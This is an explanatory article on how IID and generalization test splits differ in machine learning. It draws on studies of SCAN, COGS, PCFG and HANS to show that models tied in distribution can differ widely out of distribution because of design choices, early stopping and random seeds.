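# IID Validation and Generalization Validation: Why Models That Tie In Distribution Can Differ Out of Distribution

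## What do an IID split and a generalization split measure?

Machine learning builds a program, called a model, by fitting it to examples. To build a model that turns written commands into robot movements, developers collect commands paired with the correct movements, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters, or weights, until its outputs match those movements. The model is useful only if it also handles commands that nobody collected, so developers set some examples aside before training and score the model on them afterwards. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

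The meaning of a test score depends on which examples are held out. An IID split holds out random examples, so the test set resembles the training data. A generalization split deliberately makes the test set different, for instance by holding out all the long commands. Two models that tie on the IID test set can differ by tens of percentage points on the generalization test set.

### Training, validation and test data

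Developers usually divide their data into three sets and use one of them, the training set, to fit the model's weights. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM) when the method makes no special provision for unfamiliar data.

Fitting a model leaves the developer to choose hyperparameters, a random seed and a checkpoint. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer fixes before training, such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment to the weights. The random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so training with the same data and hyperparameters yields a different model for each seed. Checkpoints are versions of the model that developers save at intervals during a single training run.

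Developers use the validation set to choose among all these candidates, which is called model selection. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* give a small example that fits polynomials of increasing degree to the same few points. Training error cannot rise as the degree increases, because a higher-degree polynomial can fit any curve that a lower-degree one can. Validation error is lowest at degree five and then rises, so a developer would normally choose the fifth-degree polynomial.

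Early stopping applies the same idea to checkpoints. The developer checks the validation score at regular points in training and stops once it has not improved for a set number of checks (the "patience"). This helps most when some training labels are wrong or inherently uncertain. According to the *Generalization in Deep Learning* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, early stopping tends to bring little improvement when the labels are clean and the classes are truly separable. Many of the datasets that test generalization come from artificial grammars, whose labels contain no errors.

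Developers keep the test set for the final report because the winner among many candidates usually owes part of its lead in validation score to luck. Test scores also become less reliable with reuse. A developer who changes the model after a disappointing test score and tries again has begun fitting it to the test set. The Edinburgh notes mention a competitor on the data-science site Kaggle who reached second place on a public leaderboard this way, then fell below one of the supplied baselines when the organizers re-ranked everyone on fresh data.

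### What an IID test score estimates

The usual reading of a test score depends on the IID assumption. The letters stand for "independent and identically distributed": every example, in training and in testing, is an independent draw from one distribution $P$. An IID split is a division of the data that satisfies this, typically by shuffling, and "in-distribution" (ID) means the same thing. The quantity of interest is then the model's expected loss on a further draw:

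$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(y, f(x))]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ an input, $y$ its correct output and $L$ the loss. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R$ is the error rate, and accuracy is $1-R$. Textbooks call $R$ the generalization error, which is confusing here because $R$ covers only new examples from the same source as the training data.

We can't compute $R$ exactly, but the average loss on an IID test set is an unbiased estimate of it for any model chosen without using that test set. Larger test sets give more precise estimates. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, about 10,000 test examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, even in the worst case.

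When data are scarce, developers may use cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the validation set while the rest is used for training. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary least-squares regression, this procedure estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the model fitted to the data at hand. Cross-validation therefore still measures error on the population that supplied the training data.

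Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* stresses that a score on $P$ guarantees nothing about how the model will perform on another distribution, $Q$, without a further assumption about how $P$ and $Q$ are related. The Edinburgh notes call the premise that future data will match the test set "usually wrong, because the world will change".

### Splits that differ on purpose

In a generalization split, the test examples are deliberately drawn from a distribution that differs systematically from the training distribution. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) uses the term in this sense. Accuracy on data from a distribution other than the training distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, or generalization accuracy if the data belong to a generalization split.

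Length is perhaps the easiest property to vary, by training on short inputs and testing on long ones. A developer can also hold out certain combinations of parts, so that each part appears in training but those combinations do not. With real-world data, the splits often differ in where or when the data were collected. A model might train on scans from four hospitals and be tested on scans from a fifth, which has different machines and patients. For time series, developers conventionally validate on data later than all the training data and test on data later still. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, the expected drop from the validation score to the test score is a rough guide to how fast the system's performance will decay in use.

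The remaining kind of split tests whether a model relies on spurious features, properties of the input that predict the label in the training distribution but not in others. The same notes cite a 2015 study of pneumonia patients in which models associated asthma with lower risk, an artefact of selection effects in the data. A model that treated asthma as a good sign would score well on a random test set from those records, but poorly on a test set of patients for whom asthma went with worse outcomes.

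### One dataset, divided several ways

The SCAN dataset shows how much depends on the split, because its commands stay the same while the division changes. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built it from a small artificial grammar with 13 input words and six output actions. The grammar generates 20,910 commands, and each has exactly one correct action sequence. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. The command "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes:

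LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before the action, "thrice" repeats what it modifies, and "and" joins the two halves. A person who knows these rules can work out any command in the set.

SCAN's "simple" split is the IID one. It randomly assigns 80% of the commands to training and the rest to testing. TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the dataset, *scan*, lists 16,728 training commands and 4,182 test commands.

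In the "length" split, the training set contains all 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions, and the test set contains the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. For example, "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" needs 25 actions, so it is in the test set.

In the "add jump" split, the training set contains "jump" only as a bare command, along with all the commands that don't use it, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". The test set is the 7,706 commands that combine "jump" with other words. To make sure the word was familiar, Lake and Baroni repeated the bare command until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations. The catalogue's training file has 14,670 entries but only 13,204 distinct commands, and the surplus is what that repetition would produce. Lake and Baroni also ran a variant with "turn left" as the isolated command.

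The models were recurrent neural networks, then the standard tool for translation. An encoder network processes the command word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers, and a decoder network uses that list to produce the actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations, varying the type of recurrent unit, the number and width of layers, the amount of dropout (randomly switching off units in training) and whether the decoder had attention, which gives it access to the individual words of the command. They ran each one with five seeds and averaged the accuracies.

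| Split | Best configuration for that split | Best configuration overall |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Length | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| Add "turn left" | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| Add jump | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The right-hand column shows results for a single architecture, a two-layer network of LSTM units (a recurrent design with a gated memory). Its accuracy on the training data was above 99.5% in each of the main experiments, so poor fitting doesn't explain the collapse. Noise in the test score doesn't explain it either. If a network's true accuracy were 99.8%, the random draw of 4,182 test commands would shift its simple-split score by only about 0.07 points (one standard deviation), so the 99.7% precisely measures accuracy on more commands drawn from the same mix.

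That mixing makes the simple split easier than it sounds. Each test command is new as a whole, but its parts appear in training commands. When Lake and Baroni cut the training set to 2% of all commands, the network still got about 54% of the new ones right, and at 4% it got about 93%. Even the 2% training set contained every test command without "and" or "after", each about eight times on average, counting appearances inside longer commands.

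On the length split, nearly all the successes were among the shortest test sequences, and accuracy fell sharply between 25 and 26 actions. Some of the errors came from the decoder ending its output at the wrong point. When it was forced to produce the correct number of actions, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% for the best network on this split, but only from 13.8% to 23.6% for the best overall configuration.

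The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" is more surprising because the two experiments have the same design. Lake and Baroni attribute it to how the output actions appear in training. LTURN occurs throughout the training data, in commands such as "walk left", so the network is often trained to produce it in context. JUMP occurs only as the output for "jump". In the trained network, the representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk" (cosine similarities of .73 and .65, where 1 means the same direction), while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", with a similarity of only .15.

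The "add jump" split may be an unfair test. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) point out in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* that nothing in such training data strictly requires "jump twice" to mean JUMP JUMP. The training examples fit that rule, but they also fit one that makes "jump" an exception. Lake and Baroni would answer that the data show "twice" applied to every other verb, which is enough evidence for a human learner. They also added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. With eight, the best network for this task reached 38.3% on the rest, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. So the networks can learn how "jump" combines, but they need many examples, whereas a learner that applied the general rule would need none. The split measures which rule a network tends to learn when several fit the training data equally well, and no IID test score can measure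 that.

### Systematicity and productivity

The "add jump" and "length" splits correspond to two older ideas about language. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn introduced the term systematicity in 1988, in a paper arguing against neural networks as models of the mind. They claimed that the ability to understand some sentences is tied to the ability to understand others. *Systematicity Emerges in Transformers when Abstract Grammatical Roles Guide Attention* (Chakravarthy, Russin and O'Reilly, 2022) cites their example that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

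Productivity concerns size. There seems to be no longest sentence, even though speakers have finite memories. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) note in *Compositionality decomposed* that productivity is more controversial than systematicity, because nobody can show by observation that a language contains infinitely many sentences. They test systematicity with plausible pairs of words that each occur in training but never together. They test productivity by training on shorter sequences and testing on longer ones. Csordás and colleagues use "systematic generalization" in a wider sense that covers both.

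SCAN separates systematicity and productivity less cleanly. Its grammar has no recursion, so no output is longer than 48 actions, and the length split can test productivity only over a modest range. The 22-action cutoff also removes some combinations from training, and Csordás and colleagues report that these make up 80% of the length test set. A network can therefore fail the split because it lacks systematicity, so a low score doesn't show which ability is missing.

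### The missing validation set

SCAN came with training and test sets but no validation set for any of its splits. Csordás and colleagues found that the generalization splits of two other popular datasets also lack validation sets. These datasets are PCFG, which Hupkes and colleagues built from string-editing instructions, and COGS, which pairs English sentences with logical formulas. A fourth dataset, CFQ, pairs questions with database queries. It has validation data for its generalization splits, but its creators argue that developers should tune hyperparameters on the IID split alone.

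Lake and Baroni did not use a validation set. According to Chaabouni and colleagues, who adopted the same protocol, they trained every configuration, scored each directly on the test set and reported the results. Picking the best configuration by its score on the test distribution is called oracle selection. It suits a study of whether any configuration can succeed. Because it can only raise the reported score, the 1.2% on "add jump" is, if anything, an overestimate. Oracle selection does not allow a fair comparison of methods, because the test set is used to choose the configuration.

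Developers who wanted to avoid tuning on the test set needed a generalization validation set, meaning held-out shifted data separate from the final test. Most had none, so they tuned on IID data instead. Csordás and colleagues say this is common practice for both choosing hyperparameters and early stopping, and give the original COGS baseline as an example.

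## How far apart can models be when they tie on the IID split?

Csordás and colleagues trained four versions of one network on SCAN commands that need at most 26 actions. All four scored 100% on an IID validation set of held-out commands within that limit. On commands that need more actions, they scored 21%, 30%, 72% and 100%, a spread of 79 percentage points.

The networks were Transformers, the architecture that replaced recurrent networks in translation and is now used in large language models. A Transformer turns each token (a word or symbol) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where a mechanism called attention lets each token draw information from the others. Like Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks, these Transformers had an encoder for the input and a decoder that produced the output one token at a time. An answer counted as correct only if every token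 was right.

Csordás and colleagues suspected that the field was underrating Transformers. Researchers who released a new generalization dataset usually tested a Transformer as a baseline, with settings carried over from machine translation, and reported that it failed. The four versions above differ only in how they represent position and whether their layers share weights. Other experiments varied the scale of the network's input vectors and the length of training. None of these changes is a new idea about generalization, and most are considered minor details in ordinary tasks.

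### COGS and PCFG

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), one of the study's five datasets, requires models to translate English sentences into logical forms. The logical form for "A hedgehog ate the cake" includes `hedgehog (x_1) AND eat.agent (x_2, x_1)`. The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, so this part means that word 1 refers to a hedgehog, the agent of the eating event at word 2. The rest of the formula identifies word 4 as the cake, the thing eaten.

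In the training set of 24,155 examples, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject. In the generalization set it also appears as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". The generalization set covers 21 cases, with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a known word appears in a known structure where the model has not seen it. The other three are structural. In one, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The remaining two nest clauses or phrases three to twelve levels deep, while the training examples go no deeper than two. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, regard lexical generalization as "smart template filling" and the structural cases as the real test.

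Kim and Linzen's networks scored 96 to 99% on IID test data but only 16 to 35% on the generalization set, where the Transformer scored highest. A Transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Kim and Linzen concluded that the models they had tested were not capable of high generalization accuracy.

PCFG, by Hupkes and colleagues, uses string-editing instructions that can be nested. In "append swap F G H , repeat I J", "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols of F G H, "repeat" doubles I J, and "append" joins the results, so the answer is H G F I J I J. The productivity split trains on instructions with up to eight functions and tests on instructions with nine or more. The systematicity split removes four pairs of adjacent functions, such as "swap repeat", from training and tests on instructions that contain them. Hupkes and colleagues' Transformer scored 92% on a random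 split, 72% on systematicity and 50% on productivity.

### Three ways to scale an embedding

A Transformer's attention does not account for word order by itself, so the standard design sums two vectors for each input token. One is a learned embedding of the word, and the other encodes its position in the sentence with sines and cosines, whose values lie between −1 and 1. For COGS and PCFG, both vectors had 512 entries. Csordás and colleagues compared three conventions for scaling the word vector relative to the position vector.

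The original Transformer starts with small word vectors and multiplies them by $\sqrt{512}$, about 22.6, before adding the position vectors. With no scaling, the entries of the word vectors start with a standard deviation of 1, and the network adds the position vectors unchanged. Csordás and colleagues' own scheme starts the word vector entries with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}$ and divides the position vectors by $\sqrt{512}$.

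| Scaling | COGS, IID | COGS, generalization | PCFG, IID | PCFG, productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors scaled up | 100% | 78% | 92% | 47% |
| No scaling | 100% | 62% | 97% | 63% |
| Positions scaled down | 100% | 80% | 96% | 65% |

On COGS, a developer who looked only at IID accuracy would have no reason to prefer any row, although one row's generalization accuracy is 18 points lower. The gap is odd because scaling the positions down shrinks both vectors by the same factor compared with no scaling, so the initial ratio of words to positions is the same and only their overall size differs. Csordás and colleagues do not explain why the overall size matters so much.

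The schemes are less closely tied on PCFG, and the IID score carries some information there. The scheme with the lowest IID accuracy also generalizes worst, because its training was unstable. Its generalization accuracy is 47%, with a standard deviation of 27 points across seeds. Neither the IID score nor the generalization score can reliably rank the other two schemes, whose generalization accuracies of 63% and 65% are within each other's spread. The ranking also changes between datasets. Scaling the word vectors up generalizes 16 points better than no scaling on COGS, but 16 points worse on PCFG.

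### Stopping too early

The largest single gain on COGS came from training for longer. Kim and Linzen had checked the loss on the IID validation set every 500 steps and stopped training after five checks in a row without improvement. They used loss rather than accuracy, which can itself be misleading. With a training set this regular, a network soon fits the IID validation data about as well as it ever will, so the loss stops improving and the run ends 2,500 steps later.

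Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's published code. That change alone raised generalization accuracy from 35% to 65%. They then moved to their own set-up, which ran for a fixed 50,000 steps with a constant learning rate, different embedding scaling and no label smoothing (a technique that trains the network to be slightly less than certain of each answer). Their best model reached 81%. The different scaling explains little of the rise from 65% to 81%, since the original scaling already gave 78% in their code.

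They also marked the point on their own runs' accuracy curves where Kim and Linzen's rule would have stopped training. In some cases, the checkpoint the rule would have picked had less than half the final generalization accuracy.

The 35% was also fragile. When Csordás and colleagues changed the random seed in the original code from 1 to 2, accuracy fell to 2.5%, and even the type of graphics processor affected the result. They report no spread for the 65%, so it is less certain than the 81%, which held across seeds. Still, a 30-point rise from the same code is hard to reconcile with the view that COGS had shown the limit of what a Transformer can do.

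Murty and colleagues (2023) later found the same pattern in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*. They trained Transformers to turn statements into questions and to change the tense of verbs, and tested them on sentences that separate a rule based on grammatical structure from one based on word order. Accuracy on these sentences kept improving for many steps after the IID score levelled off. Training to the end instead of stopping on the IID score raised average generalization from under 40% to nearly 90% on questions and from under 50% to nearly 80% on tense. Longer training is not always enough, however, and *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), which studies the same late shift, emphasizes the composition of the training data.

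Csordás and colleagues credit longer training for the gains on PCFG too, but their detailed results make that explanation doubtful. Hupkes and colleagues trained the standard Transformer for 25 epochs (passes through the training data), and it scored 50% on productivity and 72% on systematicity. Training for about 237 epochs raised those scores to 65% and 87%, but only with a different scaling of the word vectors. When the word vectors were scaled up, as in Hupkes and colleagues' software, the long runs reached only 47% and 75%. This comparison therefore doesn't isolate the length of training as the COGS one does.

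### Knowing when to stop writing

After each token, a decoder either continues its output or ends it with a special marker, which it learns to predict like any other token. To answer a long command correctly, a network has to produce the right content and also generate more tokens before the end marker than it ever did in training.

Networks often fail only at deciding when to end their output. In *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, Dubois, Dagan and colleagues (2019) tested networks on chains of table lookups that were longer than those in training. The accuracy of the strongest baseline fell from 100% to 0% when the input grew by three tokens. Their own model's outputs were always correct up to the point where they ended, but they often ended too soon. In COGS, Kim and Linzen found that 90.3% of the errors on deeper nesting came from outputs that ended early.

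Lake and Baroni had shown that forcing a SCAN network to produce the correct number of actions raises its score. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) asked whether learning to predict the end marker also makes the rest of the output worse. They trained pairs of networks, one with end markers in its training data and one without, and evaluated both at the correct length so that neither had to predict when to stop.

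In the simplest experiment, recurrent networks read strings of two kinds of nested brackets and had to predict which kind to close. The test strings were about ten times as long as the training strings. Networks trained with the end marker scored 60 to 68%, depending on nesting depth, and networks trained without it scored 86 to 98%.

The networks' internal states suggest a reason. A network that must predict the end of a string has to track its position in the string. Newman and colleagues found that these networks' states were spread out by position, and that on long strings the states clustered at the edge of the range seen in training or left it. In networks trained on SCAN, the state instead stopped changing once the end marker became the most likely next token. When forced to continue, these networks repeated their last action or produced unrelated ones.

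SCAN's original length split is a poor test of length generalization because its 22-action cutoff also keeps some combinations out of training. The missing commands contain phrases like "walk around left thrice", which alone requires 24 actions. Newman and colleagues re-divided the data at ten higher cutoffs. At a cutoff of 26, which lets enough of these commands into training, their ordinary Transformer still scored 0%. It reached 76% when they forced the correct output length, and a Transformer trained without end markers reached 82%. The latter isn't usable in practice because it doesn't stop unless it is given the output length.

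Csordás and colleagues traced much of the Transformer's trouble to its position vectors. Standard position vectors are absolute: the 30th output token gets the vector for position 30, and a network trained on outputs of up to 26 actions has never used that vector. The end marker, meanwhile, has only ever occurred at familiar positions. Relative position embeddings encode the distance between two tokens instead. In the version they used, the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ depends on the score

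$$A_{i,j} = H_i^\top W_q^\top W_{k,E} H_j + H_i^\top W_q^\top W_{k,P} P_{i-j} + u^\top W_{k,E} H_j + v^\top W_{k,P} P_{i-j}$$

where $H_i$ and $H_j$ are the tokens' current vectors, $P_{i-j}$ encodes the distance between them, and the $W$ matrices and the vectors $u$ and $v$ are learned. The first term compares the contents of the two tokens. The second lets the content of token $i$ determine which distances matter, and the last two express general preferences for certain contents and certain distances. Position enters only through $i-j$. In "walk around left thrice", for example, the output alternates between LTURN and WALK, so the next action is always the one from two steps back, and this is as true at the 24th and last action as at the 4th.

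With a cutoff of 26, relative positions raised average accuracy from 30% to 72%, with a standard deviation of 21 points across seeds. Accuracy reached 100% only when the networks also shared weights across layers. Sharing weights without relative positions gave 21%, which was no improvement. These networks predicted their own end markers, and the version with both changes still beat Newman and colleagues' networks that had help with the length. At cutoffs of 27 and above, relative positions alone gave 94 to 100%.

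At the original cutoff of 22, both versions with relative positions scored 20%. If about 80% of the test consists of commands whose type is missing from training, a network that solved all the other commands would score about 20%. Relative positions seem to have fixed the length problem at this cutoff but left the new combinations unsolved.

The end marker does not explain every failure on long outputs. Hupkes and colleagues found that only 8% of the Transformer's wrong answers on PCFG's productivity split were correct answers cut short. In Newman and colleagues' experiments on German-English translation, removing the end marker from training made little consistent difference, perhaps because real sentences contain many other clues to their length. Recurrent networks also have trouble with long outputs, but they have no position vectors, so absolute positions can be the main cause only in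 Transformers. Even in Transformers, relative embeddings are not always the best choice. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) reports a 2023 finding that decoder-only Transformers did better on SCAN, copying and reversing with no position encoding than with explicit ones.

### Sharing weights across layers

In a standard Transformer, each layer has its own weights. Csordás and colleagues also tested Universal Transformers, which in their version apply the same weights at every layer.

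PCFG shows why this could help. Suppose a network works through an instruction one function per layer. If "reverse" always comes early in the training instructions, only the early layers learn to reverse, and the network can't reverse anything at a later stage. Without shared weights, each layer has to learn separately any function that may occur anywhere. With shared weights, every layer can apply a function once the network has learned it. Sharing also reduces capacity, as the shared version of the PCFG network has 7.9 million parameters, compared with 44.7 million for the standard one.

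The table gives mean generalization accuracy for the four combinations. The two arithmetic tasks come from a collection of school-level mathematics questions, with extrapolation sets that go beyond the training problems. A dash means training was too unstable to report. Networks with relative positions and separate layers sometimes dropped to zero accuracy and never recovered.

| Task | Standard | Shared weights | Relative positions | Both |
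|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, cutoff 26 | 30% | 21% | 72% | 100% |
| PCFG, productivity | 65% | 78% | – | 85% |
| PCFG, systematicity | 87% | 93% | 89% | 96% |
| COGS | 80% | 78% | 81% | 77% |
| Addition and subtraction | 89% | 94% | 91% | 97% |
| Place value | 12% | 20% | – | 75% |
| CFQ, hardest splits | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Csordás and colleagues could score the same trained networks on IID data for SCAN, COGS and the arithmetic tasks. All but one of the entries for these tasks correspond to an IID accuracy of 100%. The exception is the standard Transformer on place value, which averaged 80% with a very large spread. On that task, two networks with perfect IID scores differ by 55 points on the extrapolation set.

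Sharing weights helps most on tasks that apply a small set of operations repeatedly. COGS is less like that, and sharing lowers the score there by a few points. All four versions score about the same on COGS, whereas changing when training stopped moved the score by 30 points.

### A parallel study

In the same month, August 2021, a Google team published a broader search through similar design choices, *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021). They trained small Transformers on twelve generalization tasks, six of them simple algorithms such as adding numbers or reversing a list. They note that most of these tasks are trivial when training and test data come from the same distribution, and that most Transformers then score near 100%.

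On the generalization splits, the baseline averaged 13.7% across the twelve tasks and the best design 52.7%. Position encodings made much of the difference. On addition, models trained on numbers of up to eight digits and tested on nine or ten scored 0.5% with absolute positions and 98.8% with relative ones. Reaching 98.8% also required relative positions in the link between decoder and encoder, where Csordás and colleagues used none. A "copy decoder", which can reproduce a token directly from the input, doubled or tripled the COGS score in several designs.

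In both studies, weight sharing helped on PCFG and hurt on COGS. Their SCAN results also agree, with Ontañón and colleagues' best score on the original length split at 19.6%. On PCFG, Ontañón and colleagues scored lower than Csordás and colleagues, with 63% against 85% on productivity and 83% against 96% on systematicity. Csordás and colleagues attribute such differences to early stopping, embedding scaling and the choice of validation data. Ontañón and colleagues had not examined these factors, but they allow that longer training might improve their results.

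The two teams drew different conclusions from their COGS results. Ontañón and colleagues' ordinary encoder-decoder networks scored at most about 52%. They then removed the decoder and had the encoder label each input word with its grammatical role and the word it depends on, and a fixed procedure assembled the logical form from these labels. This version scored 78.4%, and they suggested that the decoder might be unable to produce the right output from the encoder's representations. But Csordás and colleagues got 80% from a standard Transformer with an ordinary decoder, so most of that apparent limit probably came from training.

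An appendix to the Google study describes a smaller case of the same kind. When the team rebuilt its Transformer in a different software library, it could not reproduce some of its results. The new library had different defaults for the starting weights and for where each layer normalizes its values. Once the team matched those defaults, it could reproduce the results.

### What the changes did not fix

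None of these changes improved accuracy much on the hardest splits of CFQ, the dataset of questions and database queries. Those splits keep the basic elements about equally common in training and test while making their combinations as different as possible. Every version averaged 20%, against 19% for the earlier baseline, with about 40% on one split and about 10% on each of the other two. On a separate CFQ split by output length, the same changes raised accuracy from 57% to 81%. The score also reached 96% on PCFG's systematicity split, which tests new combinations, so the changes don't seem to help only with length. Ontañón and colleagues did raise accuracy on the easiest of the three hard CFQ splits, from about 30% to 55%, by having the network produce its queries in a more compact notation.

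COGS is further from solved than 81% suggests, and two models with overall scores near 80% can have quite different abilities. A model that got all 18 lexical cases right and all three structural cases wrong would score 86%. Ontañón and colleagues reached 78.4% with about 85% on the lexical cases and 30%, 68% and 23% on the structural ones, where their encoder-decoder networks had scored close to zero.

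Recent work has asked whether the structural cases are a reasonable test. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) retrained a Transformer on the original COGS data and again got 0% on subjects with an attached phrase, such as "the cake on the table". They then added training sentences with another kind of modified noun, as in "a man painting the spaceship". When these phrases appeared as both subjects and objects, accuracy on the unchanged test case rose to 32%, with a standard deviation of nearly 18 points. When they appeared only as subjects, accuracy stayed at 0.2%. Moisio and colleagues infer that the network must be trained on varied noun phrases in the same roles before it treats them as interchangeable, and that the original training set has too few kinds. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*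 (2026) reports similar evidence from a system with a built-in grammar. The system scored 100% on all 18 lexical cases of COGS, by a measure based on grammatical types, but 0% on modified subjects, because the operation it needed never occurs in the training data.

Moisio and colleagues consider the two nesting cases practically impossible for ordinary encoder-decoder networks, because longer sentences have higher word positions and their correct logical forms therefore contain variable names that the network never produced in training. Kim and Linzen had foreseen this objection and found that only 0.5% of the errors on these cases were in the numbering alone. Both can be right, because Kim and Linzen's networks mostly stopped before the numbering could matter, and a network that learned to continue would then have to produce the unseen names. Ontañón and colleagues' labelling method avoids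 new variable names, which may be part of why it did much better on these cases.

### Tuning on the test set

Csordás and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in all these comparisons. They had no generalization validation sets for COGS, PCFG or SCAN, so they studied the effects of early stopping and scaling on the generalization test set itself, writing that they "had no other choice". Where they had tried several scaling schemes, they reported the one with the best test score, which is a mild form of oracle selection.

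Choosing schemes by their test scores hardly affects the main result. Csordás and colleagues chose among only two or three schemes per network and scored them on thousands of test examples (21,000 for COGS), so luck in the choice cannot produce gaps of 18, 30 or 79 points. Small differences, such as 81% against 80% on COGS, are less reliable. The larger worry is that later developers may tune many more ideas against the same test set. For this reason, Csordás and colleagues argue that every generalization split should have its own validation set.

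## How much does generalization change when only the random seed changes?

On COGS, changing only the random seed cut one network's accuracy from 35% to 2.5%. A developer can learn which of the designs and training lengths in the previous section help, but nobody can pick a good seed in advance, because the seed has nothing to do with the task.

Researchers measure such effects by training the same model many times. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a Transformer that Google had pretrained on a large body of English text. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of labelled examples. The copies had the same pretrained weights, data and hyperparameters. They differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

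### One hundred copies of BERT

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". The training pairs came from MNLI, a standard dataset for this task.

McCoy and his co-authors tested generalization on HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) had introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to test whether a model relies on shortcuts. One such shortcut, the lexical-overlap heuristic, is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but the wrong one if it is "The actor was paid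 by the judge".

HANS also covers two narrower heuristics. The subsequence heuristic assumes that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly entail "The actor danced". The constituent heuristic assumes that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly entail "The artist slept". Each heuristic gives the right answer on five sentence templates and the wrong answer on five others, with 1,000 examples per template. The only answers are "entailment" and "non-entailment", so random guessing scores 50%.

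On 9,815 MNLI pairs held out from training, the 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies gave the same label to a pair 93.1% of the time on average, and there were 526 pairs that every copy got wrong.

On HANS, the copies differed most on examples where the heuristic fails and the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words. In the simplest of these, the subject and object swap places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on the swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. The random draw of 1,000 examples would account for a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, so nearly all of this spread reflects real differences between the copies.

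### Why most of HANS hardly varied

| Heuristic | Accuracy where it succeeds | Accuracy where it fails | Standard deviation where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 93–98% | 5–55% | 12 points |
| Subsequence | 98–100% | 1–14% | 2 points |
| Constituent | 96–100% | 3–24% | 4 points |

When a heuristic gives the right answer, a model can be correct by using either the heuristic or the sentence's meaning, so all the copies score near 100%. When the subsequence and constituent heuristics give the wrong answer, most copies still follow them and score near zero. Scores this close to 0% or 100% have little room to vary.

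The training data may explain why lexical overlap is the exception. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted the MNLI training pairs that support or contradict each heuristic. Excluding pairs that also fit a narrower heuristic, 884 support lexical overlap and 189 (about one in six) contradict it. For the subsequence and constituent heuristics, only about one in 20 pairs contradicts the heuristic. Even the contradicting pairs are weak evidence, because about half have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis ("I don't care" and "I care"), and a model can learn that pattern as a separate rule. The random seed plausibly matters most when the training data contain some evidence against a shortcut, but not enough to rule it out.

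The category scores are averages, and some sentence types are exceptions. Passive sentences belong to the lexical-overlap group, yet no copy scored above 4% on the passive sentences where the heuristic fails. Within the constituent group, accuracy ranged from 14% to 70% across copies on clauses after words like "unless", as in "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor".

The training program can also change HANS scores, even when MNLI scores are nearly equal. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) fine-tuned the same size of BERT with two programs. The MNLI scores were 83.7% and 84%, but the overall HANS averages were 54% and 69%. The standard deviations across runs were 0.8 and 4 points, so seed variation can't account for the 15-point gap. Larger models did better under both programs. RoBERTa-large, a later relative of BERT, reached 80% and 82%.

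### Telling a spread from a drop

Low accuracy on shifted data can have two causes. The training data may reward a bad rule so strongly that every model learns it, or it may permit both good and bad rules, so that models from different training runs learn different ones. In the first case, models trained in the same way should all lose accuracy on shifted data. In the second, their accuracy on that data should vary.

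In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues used this distinction to test a range of practical systems, most of them at Google. They retrained each system several times, usually changing only the seed, and confirmed that the models had nearly equal IID scores. They then ran "stress tests", evaluations on data chosen to reveal a particular weakness.

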